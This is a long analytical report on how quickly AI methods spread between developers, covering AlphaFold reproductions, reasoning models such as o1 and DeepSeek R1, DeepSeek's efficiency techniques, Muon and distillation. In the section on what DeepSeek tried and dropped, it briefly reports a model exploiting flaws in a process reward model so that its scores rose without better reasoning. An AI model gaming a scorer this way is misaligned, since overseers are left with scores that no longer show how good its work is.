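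| AlphaFold 2: the same | OpenFold | 11 months | None that the CASP15 test could detect |
| AlphaFold 3: paper, with restricted code later | Teams before OpenFold3 | Under 18 months | Close, but not exact |
| AlphaFold 3: the same | OpenFold3 | Nearly 18 months to a preview | Not yet equal on every task in April 2026 |

These times are short partly because protein research had long been an open field. Laboratories around the world had been adding protein structures to a public database for decades. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on that database, and any group with the method could do the same. A university could also afford the computing, as RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips.

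The contests also helped followers. CASP14 showed other teams how far ahead DeepMind was, and its conference gave them an outline of the method. CAMEO then let Baker's group test each new version on fresh proteins without waiting two years for the next contest. A developer copying a secret system would have to guess how good the original was and whether its own changes were bringing it closer.

CASP14 had 146 entries, so many groups could understand DeepMind's outline. Baker's was the strongest of them, with years of experience and its own earlier system to build on. Even this group, the best prepared to follow DeepMind, took five and a half months to close most of the gap with AlphaFold, and a group new to the field would probably have needed longer.

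## How quickly did reasoning models spread?

Reasoning models spread about as quickly as AlphaFold, although OpenAI disclosed less about its method than DeepMind had at the CASP14 conference. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within eleven weeks two Chinese developers had released their own reasoning models. In January 2025 one of them, DeepSeek, published a model about as good as o1 and explained its training method.

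### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it may split the problem into parts, check its work, or switch approaches. Writing the chain takes extra compute every time somebody uses the model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested their model on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. It wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 62% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained to reason this way, averaged 711 tokens per problem and solved 25%.

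Asking an ordinary model the same question many times does not have the same effect. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to only 13%. Each attempt starts from scratch, so the model cannot correct a mistake it made in an earlier one.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the model's code. The developer then adjusts the weights so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If checking its work leads to more correct answers, the model will gradually do more of it.

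Developers train reasoning models by scoring their answers with a fixed rule instead of the second model used in RLHF. The rule takes less compute and is harder to exploit. It works well for mathematics and programming, but much less well for essays.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. It disclosed that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Two charts showed that o1's AIME score rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model reasoned for longer. It also included test results and several complete chains of thought from o1-preview.

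OpenAI's announcement did not name the algorithm, explain how the company rewarded the model, or describe the training data or the model's size. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full text, including "competitive advantage", since rivals could have used it to train their own models.

Rivals therefore knew that the idea worked and had a very short description of it. The charts may have been the most useful part, because they showed that using more compute for this kind of training would keep improving results. A developer who had tried it on a small scale and seen little benefit now had a reason to try again with a larger model.

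Most of the techniques behind o1 had already been published. On the day it launched, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traced it back to a prompting trick from a May 2022 paper, which found that models do better when asked to think step by step. STaR, a method also published in 2022, has a model write its own chains of thought, keeps those that end in the right answer, and trains the model on them. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. But nobody had publicly shown that these techniques, with enough compute and a good enough starting model, would produce something like o1.

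### The dates

On 22 November 2023, long before the announcement, Reuters described an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which some people at the company considered a breakthrough and which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. The table shows the time elapsed since that report and since the release of o1-preview.

| Model | Developer | Date | After o1-preview | After the Q* report |
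|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | – | 10 months |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks | 12 months |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks | 13 months |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks | 14 months |
| Kimi k1.5 (technical report) | Moonshot | 22 January 2025 | 19 weeks | 14 months |
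| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 23 weeks | 15 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks | 15 months |

The first developers to follow OpenAI with reasoning models did not necessarily match its performance. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 45% for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, it scored 55%, compared with 73% for o1-preview. Alibaba had matched o1-preview in mathematics within eleven weeks of o1-preview's release but was still well behind in science.

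R1 came much closer to matching o1 on a range of tests. OpenAI had reported in September that the finished o1 got 74% on the 2024 AIME, and R1 got 80% about four months later. The December version of o1 got 79%. R1 also matched that version in competitive programming but scored four points lower on GPQA Diamond. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions came out after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its figure for o1. It calls the o1 figure speculative because the estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training.

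If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI had the method about ten months or more before announcing it, and its lead over R1 was about 14 months or more. OpenAI would have kept the method secret for most of that time. DeepSeek took only about four months to reproduce it, if it got the idea from OpenAI's announcement. But Q* may have been something quite different, because Reuters' report described what it could do, not how it worked.

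Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and finds this plausible. If the report is true, Anthropic had a working method nearly five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the delay between o1's announcement and that release was time spent building a product.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions to copy. DeepSeek instructed the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It rewarded the model equally for correct answers and for using the tags properly.

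The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If the model writes G answers and answer i earns a reward of rᵢ, the advantage of that answer is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards are spread out. Suppose the model writes four answers, all with the right tags, and only the first is correct. The tag reward is the same for all four and cancels out, which leaves rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

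| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | No difference to learn from | No difference to learn from |

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The first and third rows show that it responds most strongly to rare results, such as one success on a hard question. To keep training stable, it limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of an answer. It also penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps.

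An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. The second network is expensive, and the prediction is especially hard when the model may later correct a mistake. GRPO doesn't need this network because it estimates the expected result from the other answers in the group. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore saved DeepSeek money and effort, but another developer could probably have trained a reasoning model without it.

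At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16% to 78%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became much more frequent after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand tidied-up chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning and general helpfulness.

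The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took about 12 days in total on 512 chips. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, including the generation of training examples, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure excludes the base model, which cost far more, and all earlier experiments. The final runs took up only a small part of the four months between o1 and R1, so most of the time must have gone on other work, as with OpenFold.

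### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek spent some of that time on methods that failed, including process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model, so its scores rose without its reasoning improving.

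DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go. This method explores many possible continuations and uses a second network to judge which look promising. A text can continue in far more ways than a Go game, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, but this made the search more likely to settle on poor solutions. DeepSeek also could not train a good enough network to judge the continuations.

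A rival guessing how o1 worked could easily have started with process rewards or search. OpenAI researchers had published a well-known paper on process rewards in 2023, and AlphaGo was the obvious example of a system that improved by searching. Because OpenAI withheld its method, rivals had to discover for themselves that something simpler worked. Guo and colleagues do not rule out that either approach could produce a good reasoning model.

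DeepSeek's first two starting models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, were also too small. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights improved substantially.

The GRPO formula suggests one reason. If all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer. If it succeeds 16% of the time, as DeepSeek-V3-Base did on the AIME, the chance is about 94%. A developer with a weak starting model could have known the full method and still concluded that it did not work.

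### Copying, inference or independent discovery?

Moonshot developed a very similar method and published it within days of DeepSeek, so it could not have taken the method from DeepSeek's paper. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) also rewarded correct final answers and compared each answer with the average reward of the group. They did not use process rewards, tree search or a second network to judge unfinished answers. Kimi k1.5 scored close to o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

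The two could still have had a common source. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's work for the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning. Both companies knew from September that the idea worked, and both could read the same older papers. Two groups that start from the same idea and try its simplest version may well end up with the same method.

DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI announced o1. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 22%, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. They chose this model because it was released before o1 and could not have learned from o1's reasoning. They do not make clear whether they ran the experiment before o1 came out. If they did, DeepSeek already had the basic idea and learned from OpenAI's announcement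 only how well it could work.

Direct copying of o1's reasoning looks unlikely. OpenAI hid the full chains of thought, and DeepSeek says its base model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1's release. R1-Zero also learned without example solutions. But the web pages in the base model's pre-training data contained many answers written by earlier OpenAI models, so R1-Zero may have learned from OpenAI indirectly. DeepSeek denies adding such answers on purpose, but outsiders can't verify this. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models.

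Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote on 28 January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He was in a position to know and had little reason to flatter a rival. OpenAI's announcement may still have helped. Most likely, OpenAI showed that the approach worked and gave the general direction, and DeepSeek and Moonshot each worked out the method for themselves.

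### Small reproductions

Researchers reproduced DeepSeek's method on a small scale within days of its publication. On 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero. They trained an Alibaba model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try out combinations and check them, and the training cost less than $30. A version with half a billion weights did not learn to do this. Countdown is far easier than the AIME, which may be why the 3-billion-weight model improved when DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model had not. TinyZero showed that the method worked, but its model could reason only about Countdown.

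Other cheap projects got better results by training on a stronger model's output. Another Berkeley group released Sky-T1 ten days before R1 came out. The group had spent under $450 training an Alibaba model on 17,000 solutions generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, and it reported results similar to o1-preview's on several mathematics and programming tests.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 questions, with chains of thought from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. If the model began to end its reasoning early, a program could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model scored 57% on the 2024 AIME, higher than o1-preview.

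Hugging Face began Open-R1 in January 2025 to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not released, including the training code and data. Within about two weeks, the project had published 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by R1. A 7-billion-weight model trained on them performed nearly as well as the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

Sky-T1, s1 and this first Open-R1 model are examples of distillation. Their low costs show how cheaply a developer can train a reasoning model once somebody else has a good one, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to produce the first. Guo and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning on an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 73% when they trained it on R1's solutions instead.

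Even in the reproductions that used reinforcement learning, it may have contributed less to the gains than it seems. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another Alibaba model, with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. The researchers think the Alibaba model could already solve many of these problems by writing out computer code, and that almost any training of this kind made it use that method more often.

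This weakens the small reproductions as evidence that the method works generally, because most of them used Alibaba's models. It does not undermine R1's results, which came from a different base model and a much longer run. But DeepSeek-V3-Base was also pre-trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues think reinforcement learning succeeded partly because the model could already produce plausible solutions. Reasoning models could therefore spread quickly because rivals already had capable base models and needed only a fairly simple method to improve them.

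## How quickly are published efficiency techniques such as DeepSeek's adopted?

DeepSeek could train R1 cheaply because it already had an efficient base model, DeepSeek-V3. It published the techniques behind V3, and several later ones, in detail and with code for running the models. Their adoption shows how fast methods spread when their discoverer hides very little. Other developers took between five months and almost two years to build the main techniques into their own large models, and some older ideas took much longer to be adopted.

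### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, 256 small networks, called experts, replace a single large one. A router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One additional expert handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Earlier models of this kind had fewer, larger experts. Using many small experts allows more specialised combinations, since there are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256.

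A router can easily end up choosing the same few experts every time, because those experts get most of the training and then score even higher. Developers used to counter this by penalising uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another remedy, which adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, DeepSeek lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their outputs count. In a trial on a model with 229 billion weights, the new method raised the score on school mathematics problems from 71% to 75% but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by about a point.

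DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that one unusually large value would reduce precision only within its own group. Its chips also kept too few digits when adding up FP8 products, so DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise format after every 128 multiplications.

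The often-quoted training cost of V3, $5.576 million, is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek says the cost figure excludes earlier research and all trial runs of designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The trial runs alone may have cost a great deal, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI. A follower with a complete recipe would pay roughly $5.6 million to repeat the final run without mistakes. DeepSeek spent more than that to develop the recipe, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

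### How much memory latent attention saves

When a language model writes, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The key helps the model decide how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. Attention has many heads, which each look for different relationships in the text, and in standard attention every head has its own keys and values. V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. Standard attention would therefore store

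2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token in every layer.

For each token, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one list of 512 numbers, from which each head can work out its own. Another 64 numbers record the token's position, for a total of 576, about 57 times fewer than the full keys and values would take. V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes instead of 500. With the memory this frees, a chip can serve more users at once.

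The 57-fold saving overstates the advance, because developers already had kinds of attention that used less memory. In multi-query attention, published in 2019, all heads share one key and one value. In grouped-query attention, published in 2023, each group of heads shares its own key and value.

| Kind of attention (128 numbers per key or value) | Numbers stored per token and layer | Compared with latent attention |
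|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 heads | 32,768 | 57 times as many |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 3.6 times as many |
| Latent | 576 | – |
| Multi-query | 256 | Less than half as many |

A developer that already used grouped-query attention with eight groups would therefore save a factor of 3.6. The other argument for latent attention is quality. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the two older methods perform worse than standard attention, whereas DeepSeek says latent attention performs about as well.

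*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its own model, compares latent attention with grouped-query attention on four tests. Latent attention at first did worse on all of them, scoring 34% against 39% on a programming test. Z.ai was adjusting the model's weights with Muon, while DeepSeek had used AdamW. After Z.ai changed how it applied Muon, latent attention rose to 37% on the programming test and came out slightly ahead on one of the other three. Z.ai describes this as matching grouped-query attention, which slightly overstates the result. Latent attention also needs more calculation for each new token, so Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third.

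### Sparse attention

With latent attention, the model stores less about each token but still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, that avoids most of this work. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, a small and fast component, the indexer, first scores each earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t:

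I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ).

Here kₛ is a short list of numbers that describes the earlier token. Each indexer head j has a weight wⱼ and its own list qⱼ, which describes the information relevant to the current token. The product qⱼ · kₛ is large when the two lists match. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the earlier tokens.

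Total computation falls by much less than this suggests, because the indexer still has to check every earlier token, although each check takes little computation. Z.ai estimates that sparse attention cuts the attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

A developer can add sparse attention to a model it has already trained. DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone to imitate the pattern of full attention, using 2.1 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion more to adapt it to attending only to the tokens the indexer selects.

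### How long other developers took

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that follows DeepSeek-V3 closely. Both models have 61 layers, latent attention and eight active experts per token. After running its own experiments, Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads to 64. Keeping 128 heads would have required 83% more compute to run the model on long texts, and in Moonshot's trials doubling the heads reduced the model's errors by only about 1%.

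The table gives the time from DeepSeek's publication of each technique to a report by another developer that used it in a large model.

| Technique | Published | Used in | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | January 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 18 months |
| Latent attention | May 2024, with DeepSeek-V2 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 months |
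| Sparse attention | September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Sparse attention | September 2025 | A.X K2, August 2026 | 11 months |

These times are upper limits, because a company has to choose a design months before it can publish the finished model, and may test it on a smaller model first. Moonshot did so with latent attention. According to a post on its Kimi website, its earlier model Moonlight already had a design similar to V3's. V3 came out in December 2024, seven months before Kimi K2, so Moonshot must have adopted the design in well under seven months.

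Z.ai adopted sparse attention much faster than latent attention, probably because sparse attention took little extra training to add. After the indexer's warm-up, Z.ai needed only 20 billion tokens of training, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used and less than a thousandth of GLM-5's training text. Z.ai had to wait to use latent attention until it was training a new base model.

Z.ai still had to find out whether sparse attention was the best choice. It tried four other ways of reducing the compute used by attention, training a small model on 190 billion tokens for each. The worst cut the score on a long-text test from 75 to 45. Z.ai's results with sparse attention were mixed, although it calls the method "lossless by construction". The model improved by six points on one test of long texts and fell by three on another.

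Developers outside China have used the technique too. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-weight model from the South Korean company SKT, which combined DeepSeek's indexer with another group's improvement to attention.

By then the original version was already going out of date. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers of such models select almost the same tokens, so running the indexer in every layer wastes computation. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, runs the indexer in only 21 of its 78 layers, and the other 57 reuse a selection from a nearby layer, according to *LongStraw* (2026), which examined the model's settings. DeepSeek changed its design as well. In its V4-Flash model, 21 layers use an indexer that selects 512 entries, and another 20 read a heavily compressed summary of the text, according to *Language Models Can Control Their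 Own Attention* (2026). A developer that copies a published design may therefore be copying one that its inventor has already replaced.

The spread of low-precision training is harder to date. Developers can convert a finished model from one number format to another, so the weights they release don't necessarily show how they trained it, and outsiders depend on what the developer reports. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by an outside reader of Moonshot's 2026 report, says that Moonshot prepared K3 during post-training to work with 4-bit numbers. This is lower precision than DeepSeek's 8 bits, but it is a different technique applied at a later stage.

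### Muon

Muon spread quickly although it did not come from a large company. Keller Jordan and six others described it in a late 2024 blog post, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites as the method's source. By July 2025, Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K2, a model with over a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the weights active for each token.

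AdamW sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a single matrix, or grid of numbers. At each step, the training program calculates

M = μM′ + G and W = W′ − η(O + λW′),

where M′ and W′ are the values from the step before. G is the latest correction, and M combines it with earlier ones, which fade at a rate set by μ. O is an evened-out version of M. A few strong patterns usually dominate the corrections, and this step gives all the patterns about the same strength, so that the network also learns from the weaker ones. W is the new matrix of weights, η sets the size of the step, and λ slowly shrinks the weights.

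Moonshot had found in its Moonlight experiments that Muon did much better than AdamW with the same compute and amount of text. But on a larger test model with 53 billion weights, some attention scores quickly grew past 1,000, which can make training fail. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, caps the scores at 100. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if a head's highest score reaches 400, the program halves both the query weights and the key weights, and the score falls back to 100. Kimi K2 needed the cap for about the first 30% of its training and had no sudden failures.

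Other developers also used Muon, though not all in the same way. Z.ai had already trained GLM-4.5 with it, and for the next generation, GLM-5, applied it to each attention head separately, which kept the attention scores stable without a cap. The notes on Kimi K3 also list a "Per-Head Muon", so Moonshot may have borrowed Z.ai's solution or arrived at it independently. *Motif 3* (2026) combined Muon with QK-Clip thirteen months after Moonshot published the fix. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it among Muon's later adopters. It may have learned from Moonshot's success with Muon, as Moonshot had learned from DeepSeek's design.

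Moonshot's success depended partly on luck. Muon has to process a whole matrix at once, while large training runs usually split matrices across many chips. *Dion3* (2026) points out that older versions of two common training programs happened to leave most matrices whole, which newer versions don't. Kimi K2's small experts also kept its matrices small. *Dion3* therefore argues that Muon needs to become more efficient and flexible before it can replace AdamW everywhere. A rival with a different set-up could have read the same blog post and reasonably given up on Muon after trying it at scale.

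### Ideas that waited for years

Mixture of experts took much longer to become common. DeepSeek's V3 report traces the problem of overused experts to a 2017 paper, and Google researchers built larger models of this type over the next few years. Yet in 2024 two of the strongest open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, were still dense, meaning they used all their weights for every token. Meta switched in 2025 with Llama 4, which *LIMINAL* (2025) lists alongside V3 as a mixture-of-experts model.

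The idea was public all that time, so secrecy can't explain the delay. One obstacle was that models used some experts more than others, and the usual penalty for this harmed the model. Another was communication, because the experts in each layer of V3 are spread over 64 chips in eight machines and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and wrote its own software to send data while the chips were calculating. A mixture-of-experts model also has to keep all its weights in memory, including the many it isn't using. A dense model that needs the same amount of computation to run is much smaller and easier to handle.

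The benefit also grew as designs improved. Moonshot found that models using one in eight of their experts for each token needed 1.69 times as much compute as models using one in 48 to reach the same accuracy. Developers who tried the early, coarser designs would have gained less for about the same effort.

Researchers were publishing on low-precision training by 2017, but FP8, an 8-bit number format, brought little benefit until chips could multiply FP8 numbers directly. Even then, developers had reason to be cautious, since rounding errors might ruin an expensive training run. DeepSeek claims to have been the first to show that FP8 training works on an extremely large model.

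In all these cases, developers knew about a method long before they had good reason to use it. Long delays in adopting modest improvements are therefore weak evidence of how quickly rivals would adopt a very large one. A company might wait for its next base model to save some memory, but it would probably not wait if a rival had just cut training costs a hundredfold.

### What closed developers use

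No similar timetable exists for companies that keep their designs secret. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the attention used in 59 model releases from 14 families, but marks it as undisclosed where the developer has not described the design well enough. Price and speed are weak evidence of which techniques a company uses, because a model could be cheaper due to latent attention, some other method, newer chips or a lower profit margin.

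OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have read DeepSeek's reports on the day they came out. They may have adopted latent attention within months, rejected it after testing, or had something as good before DeepSeek published.

The known adopters publish their designs and build on each other's work, so they may take up public ideas faster than most developers. Many developers who could use a published technique choose something else. Tan and colleagues find that attention designs are becoming more varied, even among well-documented models.

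### How much developers still publish

The leading Western companies have been withholding details for years, as DeepMind did when it delayed its Gopher paper and OpenAI did when it announced o1.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have remained much more open. DeepSeek released code with V3.2 to settle any doubt about how sparse attention works, and Z.ai's report on GLM-5 includes results for the methods it rejected. Moonshot published a report on Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with many of its software components, but released the model under its own licence.

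DeepSeek's report on V3 gives the exact schedule for the size of each training step but describes the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text in only a few general paragraphs. A rival can copy the design from the report but still has to assemble its own data.

Companies also change their policies on releasing weights. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after R1's success and cited DeepSeek as a reason. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Meta, once the most prominent Western advocate of open models, was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next model closed, and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

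## How long do withheld methods stay exclusive once a product shows that they work?

Companies that stop publishing their methods still sell products built with them, so rivals know that the methods work, can measure how the products behave, and can train their own models on the products' answers. In the four dated cases below, the first comparable rival caught up between two days and eleven months after the announcement. Some rivals may have caught up by using more compute or a different method, so the original technique could have stayed secret for longer.

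### Knowing that it can be done

Once one company shows that something is possible, others put more effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister first ran in 1954 and John Landy ran 46 days later.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this knowledge can be worth. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that an idea can work at all. If it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. After four failed attempts, the chance that the idea can work has fallen to

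0.2 × 0.7⁴ / (0.2 × 0.7⁴ + 0.8) = 5.7%.

A fifth attempt then has only a 1.7% chance of success, and most teams would stop. If a rival launches a product that depends on the idea, the team knows that it can work, and the fifth attempt has a 30% chance.

This helps only if the team guesses correctly which idea made the product work. It may search for a clever method when the rival just used more compute. The rival may also have exaggerated its claims. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If independent tests confirm this, other developers will know that a model about a third to a quarter of the size can perform as well, even if they don't yet know how to build one.

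### What speed and price reveal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its test results, its answers and the time it takes to respond. Speed, for example, gives a clue to size. To generate a token, the chips have to read all the weights that the model uses for it, so

active weights ≤ memory speed / (tokens per second × bytes per weight).

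If a machine can read 20 terabytes a second and the model writes 100 tokens a second for one user, the model can have at most 200 billion active weights at one byte per weight. Epoch AI similarly uses speed to suggest that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer weights than the full versions.

But outsiders have to guess what hardware the company uses, and efficiency techniques can mislead them about the model's size. If speculative decoding produces three tokens for each run of the large model, a model with 600 billion active weights could reach the same speed. Price is even weaker evidence of size than speed is.

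Researchers can sometimes measure a design detail exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found the widths of two older OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048 numbers) for less than $20 in access fees. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. Knowing a model's width doesn't help a rival much with training its own.

### Training on the answers

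Distillation uses a product more directly. In its original form, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to the possible next tokens. Training reduces the student's error

L = −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia, the student learns the right answer and also the most tempting wrong one.

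Customers of a commercial model usually get only the text it writes. A rival can still train a student model to predict that text, and most people now call this distillation too. The text conveys less information per token, but the rival can collect a lot of it.

DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba on the 800,000 examples it had prepared while making R1. Epoch AI estimates that these were about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total, which is less than 1/3,000 of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI also says that the smaller models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples, which a rival could do with only the answers.

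| Model | Active weights | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion (of 671 billion) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller student models did worse, by margins that varied with the test. The 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1 on MATH, a set of contest problems, but fell 22 points behind on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The smallest model scored little better there than the 25% expected from guessing. Small models can store fewer facts, and training on worked solutions does not raise that limit.

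Estimated compute savings vary just as much. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond.

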